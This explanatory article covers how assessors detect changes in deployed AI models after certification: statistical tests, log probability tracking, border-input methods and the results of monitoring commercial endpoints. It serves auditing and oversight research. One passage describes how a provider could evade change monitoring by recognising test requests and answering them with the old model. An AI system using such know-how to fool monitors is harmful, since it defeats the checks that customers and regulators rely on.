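# Automated tools for detecting change in opaque AI systems, and what they leave to human assessors

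## How AI systems are assessed and why the result may not last

AI assessment means checking an artificial intelligence (AI) system, and the organisation that provides it, against stated requirements. These may concern accuracy, fairness, safety or management, and may come from a law, an industry standard or an ethical code. The person or body that does the checking, called the assessor, may work for the provider or be independent of it. If the system passes, the assessor issues a document, such as a certificate or an audit report, that customers and regulators later rely on.

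An assessment document records how an AI system performed when the assessor examined it, but AI systems tend to change. Providers retrain them, some systems keep learning during use, and their input data change as the world does. Software can alert assessors to such changes. Researchers disagree about how much doubt this software removes and who should decide whether a change is acceptable.

### The functions of an assessment

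Assessors of AI have borrowed much of their procedure from older industries. Their vocabulary comes from the international standard ISO/IEC 17000, *Conformity assessment* (2020), which ISO/IEC confirmed as current in September 2025. The standard defines conformity assessment as a demonstration that a product, process, system, person or body fulfils specified requirements. Its core terms come from a vocabulary for certifying traditional manufactured goods.

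ILNAS's *Conformity Assessment* (2024), an overview from Luxembourg's standards body, presents the procedure as a sequence of functions. To see how they fit together, suppose a bank asks an outside body to certify its credit-scoring model, which estimates how likely each loan applicant is to default.

In selection, the assessor plans the assessment by deciding which requirements apply and picking a sample of past applications for the test. The requirements might be that the model misjudges no more than a certain share of applicants and errs about equally often for men and women. In determination, the assessor gathers evidence by running the model on the sample, inspecting documents and interviewing the developers. Software that gathers such evidence automatically is a determination tool. In review, someone checks that the evidence is adequate, decides whether the model meets the requirements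 and issues a statement of conformity. Standards call issuing this statement "attestation", though computer engineers use that word for a signed report from a secure processor on the software it has loaded.

The remaining function, surveillance, applies when the thing under assessment changes over time, so the assessor repeats the earlier steps at intervals to keep the statement valid. Standards bodies therefore expected some objects to change, but the usual arrangement assumes that they change slowly or that someone will notice. In *AI Impermanence*, Brecker, Lins and colleagues (2025) cite data-protection certificates in the European Union, which are checked yearly and last three years as long as the system does not change substantially. They advise against any fixed period for AI. The bank's model might stop meeting its requirements two months after certification because the economy had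 changed, even if no one had altered the model.

Different parties can carry out these functions. An assessment is first-party if the bank's own staff make it, second-party if a customer or a consumer organisation does, and third-party if a body with no interest in the model does. ILNAS generally prefers third-party assessment because impartiality inspires more trust, but it accepts that a provider's own specialists may be better equipped to assess a new and complex product.

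### Impermanence

Brecker and colleagues, who interviewed AI experts from industry and research, use "impermanence" to mean the tendency of an AI system's behaviour or fitness for use to change after assessment. They sort it by cause into change by accident, by update and by design. In the summary *New Paper Accepted*, co-author Bena describes accidental change as unintended, change by update as occasional and change by design as certain.

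Change by accident includes flaws already in the data, shifts in real-world conditions, and new hardware or technical set-ups. For the bank, a recession that made formerly safe borrowers default would be an example. Hidden flaws can take a long time to surface. One data scientist told Brecker and colleagues about a healthcare system that measured people's steps to detect certain illnesses. It did well in testing, which had not included anyone with a particular rare illness that altered the way they moved. When a person with that illness used the system, the developers at first suspected a fault in the device that sent the data.

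Deliberate updates can have unintended effects. The bank might retrain its model on last year's loans, or extend it to a new region, and find that accuracy has dropped or that a bias has appeared. The interviewees named this risk as one of the main reasons many organisations do not retrain at all. Without retraining, the model remains the one that was certified, but changes in the world around it can still make its decisions about applicants worse.

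Some AI systems change by design, learning from new data during operation without a developer's involvement. According to Brecker and colleagues, most AI systems do not yet work this way, and people decide when to feed in new data. When a system does learn continuously, each round of learning may make the last assessment out of date, and the rounds can follow each other too quickly for anyone to examine what has changed.

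Instacart, an American company whose workers shop for groceries on customers' behalf, used a model to predict whether particular products would be available at particular stores. Vanian (2020), in *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic*, reported that the model became increasingly inaccurate from mid-March 2020, and that a measure of how many items shoppers found fell from 93% to 61%. Customers had begun to stockpile toilet paper, hand sanitiser and eggs, but the model's training data reflected calmer shopping habits. Instacart has also blamed disrupted supply chains and labour shortages, which made stocks fluctuate quickly.

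The engineers retrained the model on no more than ten days of data instead of several weeks, ran its predictions every hour instead of every three, and adjusted its settings. By June the metric had recovered to about 85%. These updates would have been another reason to reassess any certificate for the original model. Brecker and colleagues cite the same episode, but they describe a model that suggested replacements for missing products, and they suspect that the company noticed the drop too late. In Vanian's account, the model predicted availability, and the engineers noticed the problem because the metric fell.

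Instacart got evidence of failure almost at once because its shoppers marked each item as found or not found. Many providers don't get feedback this quickly. A bank, for example, may wait months or years to learn whether a borrower defaults.

### Opacity and levels of access

An assessor who suspects that a model has changed will want to inspect it. Two separate obstacles, both covered by the word "opaque", can hinder this.

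One obstacle is restricted access. The bank may let the assessor submit applications and read the decisions, but refuse to hand over the model. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) reports that competition is making AI companies more restrictive about their data and model designs, and that external researchers often have to work from outputs alone. The other obstacle is that a neural network's behaviour results from a very large number of numerical weights, and even people with full access to the model cannot read its reasons from them. Brecker and colleagues found that assessors often cannot foresee which data points will alter a model's logic during retraining, and may have to work backwards from the new behaviour.

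An AI system can be opaque because its workings are undisclosed or because they are hard to interpret, and either obstacle can occur without the other. If a bank's model is a short table of points for income and age, it becomes clear as soon as the bank discloses it. The developers of some large language models, such as DeepSeek and Qwen, publish their weights for anyone to download, but the models remain hard to interpret. A contract or a law can provide access to a system, but making its workings understandable is a research problem.

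Three levels of access are in common use. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines black-box access as being able to query a system and observe its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as log probabilities. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it gives every possible next token a probability; the log probability is the logarithm of that number. White-box access is full access, including the weights and the activity inside the model as it processes an input.

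In the bank's case, a black-box assessor would see that the model approved the same applicant in January and June. A grey-box assessor might see that the estimated risk of default had risen from 4% to 9%, which is strong evidence of a change although the decision is the same. A white-box assessor could tell whether the January and June weights differ by comparing them directly, but would still have to work out what the difference means.

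Papers define the access levels differently, especially the middle one, grey-box. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), each level includes the ones below it, and grey-box access includes the intermediate reasoning that some models write out before answering, which Charnock and colleagues sometimes count as part of black-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), on investigations after an incident, uses "grey-box" only for having logs, prompts and other deployment records without the model's internals. For detecting change, the useful part of grey-box access is seeing outputs together with their probabilities. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) adds "outside-the-box" access, meaning code, documentation, data and the provider's own test results.

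Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of the most capable models often get only black-box access, and have days rather than weeks to use it. Companies have some reason for caution, since an outsider can use log probabilities to work out a model's size and details of its architecture. But this means that the third-party assessor, whose statement carries the most weight with the public, usually has the least access to the system.

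### Telling a change from noise

A black-box assessor cannot reliably detect a change in a language model by sending the same request twice, because the outputs can differ even when the model has not changed. Language models usually pick tokens partly at random, and even their log probabilities fluctuate between identical requests. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) traces the fluctuation in log probabilities to the other requests that a computer is processing at the same time and to differences in the hardware that handles each request. The bank's model may always give the same score for the same application, but its applicants vary from month to month, so its error rate will vary even if nothing is wrong.

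Statisticians deal with this kind of noise with a hypothesis test. The test starts from a null hypothesis, which Kellogg School of Management's *Hypothesis Testing* describes as typically a statement that "nothing" special is going on. Here it is "no change". The assessor collects data and works out how surprising they would be if the null hypothesis were true. If they are surprising enough, the assessor rejects the hypothesis and reports a change.

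Suppose the bank's model misjudged 10% of applicants when it was certified. Each month the assessor checks 100 decisions whose outcome has since become known, and raises an alarm if 16 or more were wrong. If the true error rate is still 10%, chance alone will produce 16 or more errors in about 4% of months, which is the false alarm rate. If the true rate has doubled to 20%, the count will reach 16 in about 87% of months, which is the test's power. In the other 13%, the assessor misses a real deterioration. JMP's *Hypothesis Testing* calls a false alarm a Type I error and a missed change a Type II error. The assessor controls the false alarm rate by choosing a significance level in advance.

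Moving the alarm threshold makes one mistake rarer and the other more common:

| Alarm threshold (errors in 100 decisions) | False alarm rate | Power if the error rate rises to 20% | Power if it rises to 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 or more | 12% | 95% | 31% |
| 16 or more | 4% | 87% | 14% |
| 18 or more | 1% | 73% | 5% |

The last column matters to anyone reading a tool's report because power always refers to a change of a particular size. A test that detects a doubling of errors may rarely detect a smaller rise, so a month without an alarm is weak evidence that the error rate has stayed at 10% rather than risen to 12%. More data would increase the power. With 1,000 decisions and an alarm at 117 errors, the power against a rise to 12% increases from 14% to about 63%, while the false alarm rate stays at about 4%.

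Repeating a test also makes false alarms more likely. A test with a 4% false alarm rate, applied to fresh data every month, has a nearly 40% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year. Anyone who tests hourly has to set a much stricter threshold or accept frequent false alarms.

Many tools report a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if nothing had changed. For a month with 18 errors, it is about 1%. Researchers often prefer to compare tools by their AUC ("area under the curve"), a score that does not depend on any one threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen changed model produces a stronger signal than a randomly chosen unchanged one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The monthly check of 100 decisions has an AUC of about 0.98 for a rise in the error rate to 20% and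 about 0.67 for a rise to 12%. Even when the AUC is high, someone still has to choose the threshold, and that choice depends on whether a missed change or a needless investigation would do more damage.

### Three questions about a change

The test in the bank example was for a rise in errors. An assessor might also want to know whether the bank had replaced the model, or why the model had begun to turn down applicants it used to accept. These three questions call for different evidence, and a reliable answer to one may be no help in answering the others.

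An assessor can find out whether a model has changed by comparing its outputs on identical inputs at two dates, without knowing which outputs are correct. Chauvin and colleagues do this with log probabilities. Their method flags any systematic difference but does not distinguish a new model from new hardware, and they acknowledge that it gives no information about the exact nature of the change. To measure performance, an assessor needs the right answers, such as which borrowers defaulted. Explaining new behaviour requires some account of what the model has learned or what has happened to its data.

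At Instacart the problem began with shoppers, so a tool that only compared the model's current and earlier outputs on fixed inputs could have correctly reported no change while the metric fell towards 61%. Conversely, if the bank moves its model to new servers and every score shifts in the fourth decimal place, a sensitive test will raise an alarm although no applicant is worse off. Retraining might also reduce the overall error rate while making the model less accurate for self-employed applicants. Whether that is an improvement depends on the requirements, and Brecker and colleagues found that assessors have no reliable way to separate desired from undesired changes while a system is running.

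People disagree about which tools to rely on most, partly because they start from different questions. Those who favour testing outputs hold that an outsider can query an endpoint, the network address at which a provider serves a model, at regular intervals and detect even small changes from the replies. Others would rather establish which model is running, either by recognising characteristic patterns in its answers or by requiring cryptographic or hardware proof from the provider. Supporters of monitoring for harm want an alarm only when a shift in the data or the model pushes errors or risk above an agreed limit. Researchers who inspect internals try to explain new behaviour from the weights and activity of the old and new versions. Those who argue for human judgement hold, as Brecker and colleagues do, that tools can reduce an assessor's uncertainty but cannot remove it, so people still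 have to interpret the evidence and answer for the decision.

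## Testing outputs to find out whether a model has changed

An assessor who cannot look inside a model can still test whether it has changed by comparing its replies over time. On the day of the assessment, the assessor sends a fixed set of requests to the provider's endpoint and stores the replies. Later, the assessor sends the same requests again and checks whether the replies differ by more than chance would explain. The assessor doesn't need to know the correct answers, have a copy of the model or get help from the provider, so the method works for closed models as well as open ones.

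A model's name is a poor guide to whether it has changed. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out that the name refers to a whole service, including the model's weights, the provider's standing instructions, safety filters and serving software, and that providers often change these parts without changing the name. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and OpenAI withdrew it within four days. The name stayed the same throughout, so anyone who had tested the model shortly before could not tell whether the results still held. Changes can also be accidental: *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 that went unnoticed for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

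OpenAI has offered customers a code called the "system fingerprint", which it says identifies the set-up behind each reply. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes over two months in 2026, using one prompt and identical settings for six model names. A dated version of GPT-4o, which customers would expect to stay fixed, returned 37 different codes, the fewest of the six. GPT-4.1 returned 223. An assessor who treated every new code as a new model would have to reassess constantly. OpenAI now marks the fingerprint as deprecated.

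Further training usually alters all of a model's weights, so its effects spread, and an assessor can often detect a change by testing replies without guessing which abilities were affected. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, trained the open model Llama-3 8B a little further on computer code and then asked it to continue passages from Wikipedia. Their test detected the change more than half the time after only 42 training steps. A bank that uses a hosted language model to summarise loan applications may therefore learn of a change from requests that have nothing to do with loans. Such requests can be very short and cheap, so an outsider can send them every hour and keep expensive examinations for when a change seems to have occurred.

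### Early studies and their dependence on right answers

The first researchers to track hosted models measured accuracy. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Did the Model Change?*, studied commercial prediction APIs, which let a customer's software send data to a provider's model and get an answer back. They tested services for recognising speech, facial emotion and the tone of a text on the same labelled datasets in spring 2020 and spring 2021. Accuracy changed by more than one percentage point in 12 of 36 combinations of service and dataset. Most of these changes were between one and three points, but the accuracy of Google's speech service changed by more than 20 points on one set of spoken digits. Amazon's service for judging tone improved on three datasets and got worse on a fourth.

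An overall score can hide changes in the errors a model makes. IBM's speech service lost seven points on another set of spoken digits, partly because the newer version often mistook "four" for "five". If it had improved on some other digit by the same amount, the score would have stayed the same. Chen and colleagues therefore estimated a confusion matrix, a table of how often each true class receives each label. This takes many labelled examples, and the provider charges for every call. Their algorithm samples more of the kinds of example for which its estimates are least certain. This cut the number of calls by up to 90%, but someone still has to supply the labels.

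In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT. They asked each version whether 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, were prime or not. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The March version of GPT-4 usually worked through the problem before answering, and its responses averaged 638 characters. The June version gave only an answer, about four characters long, and called nearly every number composite.

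That habit produced a score of about 50% only because half the numbers were composite. On a test of composites alone, the June version would have scored nearly 100% and looked like an improvement. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks do not fully cover ChatGPT's behaviour and call for continuous monitoring. Their study shows how much an update can change a model's behaviour, but it is not evidence of undisclosed change, because OpenAI had labelled the two versions as different.

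Benchmarks, the standard sets of questions used to score models, are also expensive to repeat. Chauvin and colleagues describe DailyBench, a project that ran a benchmark on five language models four times a day but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Gao and colleagues write that benchmark audits usually make the model choose its most likely token at every step. Such audits don't measure the probabilities the model gives to other tokens, although customers often receive text sampled from the full range of probabilities.

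### Why identical requests give different results

Some of the variation between responses to identical requests is deliberate. A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit. The serving software uses a setting called temperature to turn these scores into probabilities, then picks a token at random according to those probabilities. A token with logit *z* has a probability proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the software often picks a token other than the one with the highest logit. Lowering the temperature makes the highest-scoring token more likely, and at zero the software should always pick it.

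Setting the temperature to zero does not make the replies identical, because the logits vary with the server's load and hardware. Computers round the result of each arithmetic step, so the order of the steps can change the final answer. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and its software may group the additions differently for batches of different sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a customer cannot see or control.

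These rounding differences are tiny and usually have no visible effect, because one token is much more probable than the others. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one ranks first. *MarginGate* (2026), which proposes a way to remove this variation, examined cases in which a different batch size changed the chosen token. In the Llama and Qwen chat models it tested, the two competing tokens were always near the top of the ranking. In a smaller model derived from DeepSeek, however, about 10% of the changes involved a token from outside the top 50.

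An outsider can deal with the fluctuation by averaging over many replies, or can look for the near-ties and use them as sensors.

### Model equality testing

Gao and colleagues treat change detection as a comparison of two collections of text. In their main experiments, they collected 250 continuations, ten for each of 25 openings of Wikipedia passages in five languages. Each continuation was up to 50 tokens long, generated at a temperature of 1. An assessor who wants to know whether an endpoint has changed collects one such sample now and another later.

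The test needs a measure of how similar two continuations are, called a kernel. Gao and colleagues chose a kernel, related to the Hamming distance, that counts the positions at which two continuations of the same prompt have the same token. If each word is a token, "The bank was founded in 1920" and "The bank was sold in 1920" agree at five of six positions.

The next step is to calculate the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, which compares the likeness within each sample to the likeness between them:

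MMD = (average likeness within the old sample) + (average likeness within the new sample) − 2 × (average likeness between the samples)

If pairs of old continuations agree on average at 30% of positions, pairs of new ones also agree at 30%, and pairs of one old and one new agree at only 27%, the MMD is 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.27 = 0.06. If the model has not changed, the mixed pairs should agree about as often as the others, so the MMD should be close to zero.

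The assessor can use a permutation test to check whether 0.06 could be due to chance. A computer repeatedly mixes the old and new continuations, splits them into two groups at random and recalculates the MMD. If only 1% of the random splits give an MMD of 0.06 or more, the p-value is 0.01.

A kernel that counted only identical continuations would detect any difference given enough samples. But two 50-token texts are rarely identical, so 250 samples may contain no matches to count. The Hamming kernel gets some information from every position, but it can miss differences in how words are combined. Suppose one model replies "yes, approve" half the time and "no, reject" the other half, while a second replies "yes, reject" and "no, approve" equally often. Each word is as common at each position in one model as in the other, so the Hamming test cannot tell the models apart, however many samples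 it uses.

Exact matching works better where a model has few options. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the MMD to AI agents, which choose among tools such as a search engine or a calculator. It counts two choices as alike only if the agent picked the same tool for the same type of request. With few tools to choose from, identical choices are common, and enough samples will reveal any difference in how often the agent picks each tool.

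With ten samples per prompt and a false alarm rate of 5%, the Hamming test had a median power of 77.4% for detecting watermarking, which hides a statistical signature in the text, and quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save money. The test was much weaker against the mildest form of quantisation. It almost always detected the replacement of one model by another, except within the Llama family, where its power was about 75% for some pairs.

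In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues ran the test on 31 commercial endpoints serving Llama models. They compared each endpoint with a trusted copy of the published weights, not with the endpoint's own past outputs. Eleven endpoints differed from the trusted copy, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Endpoints with a larger MMD tended to show a larger difference in accuracy on programming problems, but differences in MMD accounted for only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap. A large MMD therefore means that the text is different, but its quality may be the same.

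### Log probability tracking

The probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens carry much more information than the one token it returns. Chauvin and colleagues send an endpoint the letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, together with the log probabilities of the most likely candidates. Providers that support this return log probabilities for 5 to 20 candidates.

The values fluctuate from one request to the next, so the method repeats the request and averages. In the laboratory, Chauvin and colleagues compared ten old replies with ten new ones. For each token they took its mean log probability in the old replies and in the new ones, and calculated the absolute difference. The test statistic *S* is the average of these differences over all the tokens:

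*S* = (1/*n*) × Σ |old mean − new mean|

Here *n* is the number of different tokens that appear in any of the replies. If a token is listed in one reply but not in another, the method gives it the lowest log probability listed in the reply where it is missing, since its true value cannot be higher than that.

Suppose there are two tokens. The first has a mean log probability of −0.90 in the old replies and −0.80 in the new ones, and the second has −1.20 and −1.50. The differences are 0.10 and 0.30, so *S* is 0.20. A permutation test then shows whether 0.20 is unusual. The computer pools the twenty replies, splits them at random into two groups of ten and recalculates *S*. If 3 of 1,000 random splits give an *S* of 0.20 or more, the p-value is 0.003.

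One arbitrary letter is enough as a prompt. Chauvin and colleagues tried 16 prompts and found that the longest, at 33 tokens, improved the AUC by only about 0.01 over the shortest. This fits the idea that most changes to a model affect its behaviour on almost every input.

### B3IT and border inputs

Most endpoints do not return log probabilities, so Chauvin and colleagues devised Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), which uses only the first token of each reply. It relies on border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens are tied as the most likely first token.

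The method looks for border inputs by sending thousands of very short prompts to the endpoint, three times each, at the lowest temperature available. Most prompts produce the same token every time. Those that produce different tokens are border inputs, and the method sends each of them another 50 times to record how often each token appears.

Lowering the temperature makes a border input extraordinarily sensitive. Suppose that two tokens tie exactly, and that a small change to the model then raises the logit of one of them by 0.01. The formula for temperature gives these results:

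| Temperature | Share of the favoured token before the change | Share after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50.2% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 73% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 99.995% |

An assessor would need hundreds of thousands of samples to detect the change reliably at a temperature of 1, but only a handful at 0.001.

Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They use a squared signal-to-noise ratio to measure how easy a small change is to detect. For two tied tokens, the ratio for a single sample is *d*²/(4*T*²), where *T* is the temperature and *d* is the amount by which the change moves the two logits apart. Halving the temperature quadruples the ratio, which grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero. The only exceptions are changes that move the tied logits by exactly the same amount, which almost no change does.

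When a prompt has one clearly most likely next token, lowering the temperature makes a small change in the model harder to detect. The chance of drawing any other token shrinks exponentially as the temperature falls, which outweighs the growth of 1/*T*². The ratio therefore falls to zero, and the model returns the same token before and after the change.

Chauvin and colleagues found many exact ties between logits, which in theory should almost never occur. They attribute the ties to rounding and to fluctuation between requests. At a temperature of zero, B3IT therefore depends on noise that other tests have to overcome. Border inputs would probably become scarcer if providers adopted serving software that gives the same result for every batch size.

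In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, a blog post on both methods, Chauvin reports that many endpoints behave differently at a temperature of exactly zero than their behaviour at very low temperatures would suggest. He suspects that providers have special rules for zero, but cannot fully explain the jump. The proof concerns temperatures approaching zero, whereas the monitoring used zero itself, so the evidence that the deployed method works comes from the experiments.

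### From the simple rule to the deployed one

The theory leads to the support-mismatch test, which compares the tokens that a border input produced in the reference sample with those it produces now. The test raises an alarm if either set contains a token missing from the other.

The rule quickly detects a broken tie. If a border input used to produce two tokens equally often and now always produces one, the other will be missing from the new list. With 50 reference samples, the chance that it was also missing from the old list is negligible.

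The rule can raise false alarms. If the model has not changed and the two tokens are still tied, three new samples will all be the same token with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25, and the rule will wrongly report a change. With ten new samples, the probability falls to 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.002. However, ten samples cost more than three times as much as three, and repeating one prompt does not help detect a change that does not affect that tie.

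The deployed version instead sends five border inputs three times each. Chauvin and colleagues found that spreading requests over several inputs detects more changes for the same money. The simple rule would work worse with five inputs, since an unchanged model would cause a false alarm on at least one of them 76% of the time. The rule also gives only a yes or no, and Chauvin and colleagues needed a score with an adjustable threshold to calculate an AUC. They therefore calculate the total variation distance between the old and new token shares for each input (half the sum of the absolute differences) and average it over the five inputs.

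If two tokens each had an old share of 50%, three identical tokens give a distance of 0.5, and a two-to-one split gives about 0.17. For an unchanged model, the average over five such inputs will be around 0.25. It reaches 0.5 only if all five inputs return three identical tokens, which has a probability of 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. In the field, Chauvin and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5 and also required the average to stay below it for at least four days and then above it for at least as long.

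The threshold makes the field version less sensitive than one might expect from the theory. A small change that merely breaks all five ties produces an average distance of about 0.5, which is at the threshold. A different model that begins its replies with entirely new tokens produces a distance of 1. The rule should therefore catch replacements reliably, but small adjustments only some of the time.

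### Results on graded changes

Comparing methods requires changes of known size. Chauvin and colleagues built the TinyChange benchmark, which makes 58 altered versions of a model. Some are fine-tuned, or trained further, on real conversations for between 1 and 512 steps. Others are pruned, which means removing anywhere from about a thousandth of their weights to all of them. The rest have random noise added to their weights. For the tracking paper, they applied TinyChange to five open models with between 0.5 and 8 billion weights.

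They compared log probability tracking with model equality testing and with a set of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions from MMLU, a well-known benchmark of knowledge:

| Method | AUC | 95% confidence interval | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

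The intervals for log probability tracking and the algebra questions overlap considerably, so the difference in overall accuracy may be partly due to chance. The difference in cost is clear. Tracking also did better on the smallest changes. On pruned models, equality testing reached an AUC of 0.9 when half the weights were removed, the algebra questions when a sixteenth were removed, and tracking when about a thousandth were removed. Tracking could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning.

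Equality testing looks worse here than in the simulations by Gao and colleagues, mainly because TinyChange includes much smaller changes than those they set out to detect. The yearly costs are based on GPT-4.1 prices and one sample per prompt every hour, so gathering ten new samples per prompt takes ten hours.

The B3IT paper used a harder version of TinyChange, with nine models and even smaller changes, so its scores are not comparable with those from the original. On that version, B3IT had an AUC of about 0.9 at $2.2 a year, which covers a complete test of fifteen requests every hour. The next best text-only method, a version of equality testing run at zero temperature, scored 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. B3IT's AUC for detecting a single step of fine-tuning was 0.87. Chauvin and colleagues found that log probability tracking was still somewhat more accurate where it was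 available.

Both sets of results come from models with at most 9 billion weights, running on the researchers' own computers. The researchers imitated a busy server by mixing their prompts with other people's conversations, but a commercial provider also moves requests between different kinds of machines. The tests could perform better or worse on a large commercial model.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a system that sends the same prompts to every endpoint, 800 requests at a time, and converts the first token of each reply into a list of numbers that reflects the token's meaning and use. It then compares old and new replies with a permutation test based on the distance between them. The system combines the evidence from successive rounds using e-values, which are measures of evidence whose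 expected value is at most 1 when nothing has changed. This allows it to check for change after every round without the build-up of false alarms that affects ordinary repeated tests.

In trials on their own server, Leshin and colleagues changed the model's family, version, precision, serving software and temperature, one at a time. The monitor detected every change in the next round except a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, which took 18 rounds. It raised no false alarms. Most of the changes were large, so the trials are weak evidence of how the monitor would perform on TinyChange.

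One criticism of B3IT is that it needs its own prompts for each endpoint, and may need new ones after every change. This is true, and border inputs do not carry over from one model to another. But searching for them cost less than half a cent per endpoint in the B3IT study, and each check afterwards takes 15 requests instead of 800. This matters more to someone who wants a uniform record across many providers than to an assessor watching one model.

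### What monitoring of commercial endpoints has found

Chauvin and colleagues tracked log probabilities at 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, an average endpoint would change two or three times during a three-year certificate.

The rate of suspected changes varied widely between providers. Fireworks had nine in the equivalent of 4.1 years of observing a single endpoint, while OpenAI had none in 6.9 years. All but three of the suspected changes affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be the most stable, since anyone can download the original.

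Chauvin and colleagues could not check most of these findings because no list of true changes exists. When they asked some of the providers, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The researchers had set a very strict threshold to avoid false alarms. *S* had to exceed 1.0, meaning the typical token had become about 2.7 times more or less likely, and had to be at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. The count therefore probably leaves out many smaller changes of the kind the method detected in the laboratory.

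One of the 37 looks harmless. At an endpoint run by Chutes, the tokens on the list changed but their probabilities stayed the same. Chauvin and colleagues think the provider made a superficial change to how the system converts tokens into text.

In the smaller B3IT study, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirms one of them. On 29 January 2026, the provider Together AI began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with about twice as many weights. Customers who had not read the changelog would have kept using the old name. Two other changes involved a DeepSeek model that Together AI had replaced a few days earlier, but they occurred at other providers, so the connection is a guess.

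Leshin and colleagues describe another confirmed case. In December 2025, Stability Monitor detected a change at an endpoint run by the provider Parasail, which confirmed that a machine had failed and that the company had switched to a different hardware supplier.

### Where output tests fall short

The most sensitive of these tests needs log probabilities, which most endpoints don't return. When Chauvin and colleagues tried 710 endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models, only 164 (23%) returned them. B3IT works at more endpoints, but it needs a border input to track. In a separate survey of 131 inexpensive endpoints, they found at least one border input at 73% to 78% of endpoints, depending on how many prompts they tried and whether they included models that reason before answering.

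The first token a reasoning model produces is part of its reasoning, and B3IT can use that token only if the provider shows the reasoning. Amazon hid it for two OpenAI models in the survey, so the method does not work on them there.

Providers can also prevent short requests. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models when customers reached them through OpenRouter, which multiplies the price of a one-token test. The same models still accepted shorter requests through OpenAI's own service.

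Some changes affect the tested outputs too little to be detected. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training a small set of additional weights instead of the whole model. All the methods in the tracking paper had trouble detecting changes made this way. Chauvin and colleagues found that 256 steps of LoRA moved the weights of a small Qwen model about as far as one step of ordinary fine-tuning. A small change in the weights can still change behaviour in ways that matter to a customer. Tests of the first token can also miss a change that affects only later ones, such as a setting that makes answers shorter at busy times.

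A provider that wanted to deceive an assessor could try to recognise the test requests and answer them with the old model. A one-letter prompt sent every hour would be easy to recognise. Chauvin and colleagues think this deception would be risky because it could create inconsistencies elsewhere, and because discovery would hurt the provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. Ristea and Mavroudis are less reassured and suggest disguising tests as ordinary traffic.

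Comparing a model's outputs with its past outputs also requires the past outputs to have been fairly stable. *KBF* (2026), which proposes a rival test, excludes B3IT, log probability tracking and Stability Monitor from its comparison for this reason. It concerns relay services, which resell access to other companies' models and often switch between suppliers, so an endpoint's history is a poor baseline. Ordinary providers can be just as unstable. In November 2025, nearly every check by Leshin and colleagues on DeepInfra's version of Kimi K2 reported a change, while the version run by Moonshot, the company that made the model, never changed.

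Ristea and Mavroudis go further and argue that serving set-ups vary enough to defeat methods that use the distribution of outputs as a direct proxy for the model. The tracking study suggests that the problem is more manageable. The endpoints where it found no change between June and December 2025 include a dated version of GPT-4o. Ristea and Mavroudis counted 129 different fingerprints for that version the following spring. The periods differ and the study's threshold for detecting a change was strict, but frequent changes of set-up need not produce frequent alarms.

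None of these tests reveals the cause of a change, so the assessor has to ask the provider. Chauvin and colleagues consider this limitation acceptable, because any systematic change can affect a customer's application and providers ought to disclose it. Chauvin wants providers to announce every change to their models and infrastructure, including small ones, so that customers can check whether their uses still work. He also asks them to return log probabilities when there is little risk of someone using them to copy the model.

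## Checking or proving which model is being run

An endpoint can behave consistently and still run the wrong model. Suppose an assessor examines a language model at its developer's offices, and a bank then buys access to that model from a hosting company. If the company has served a cheaper version from the first day, comparing new replies with past ones will not reveal the substitution, because both come from the cheaper version. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes this problem for outside evaluators, who cannot confirm that the model they tested is the one customers receive.

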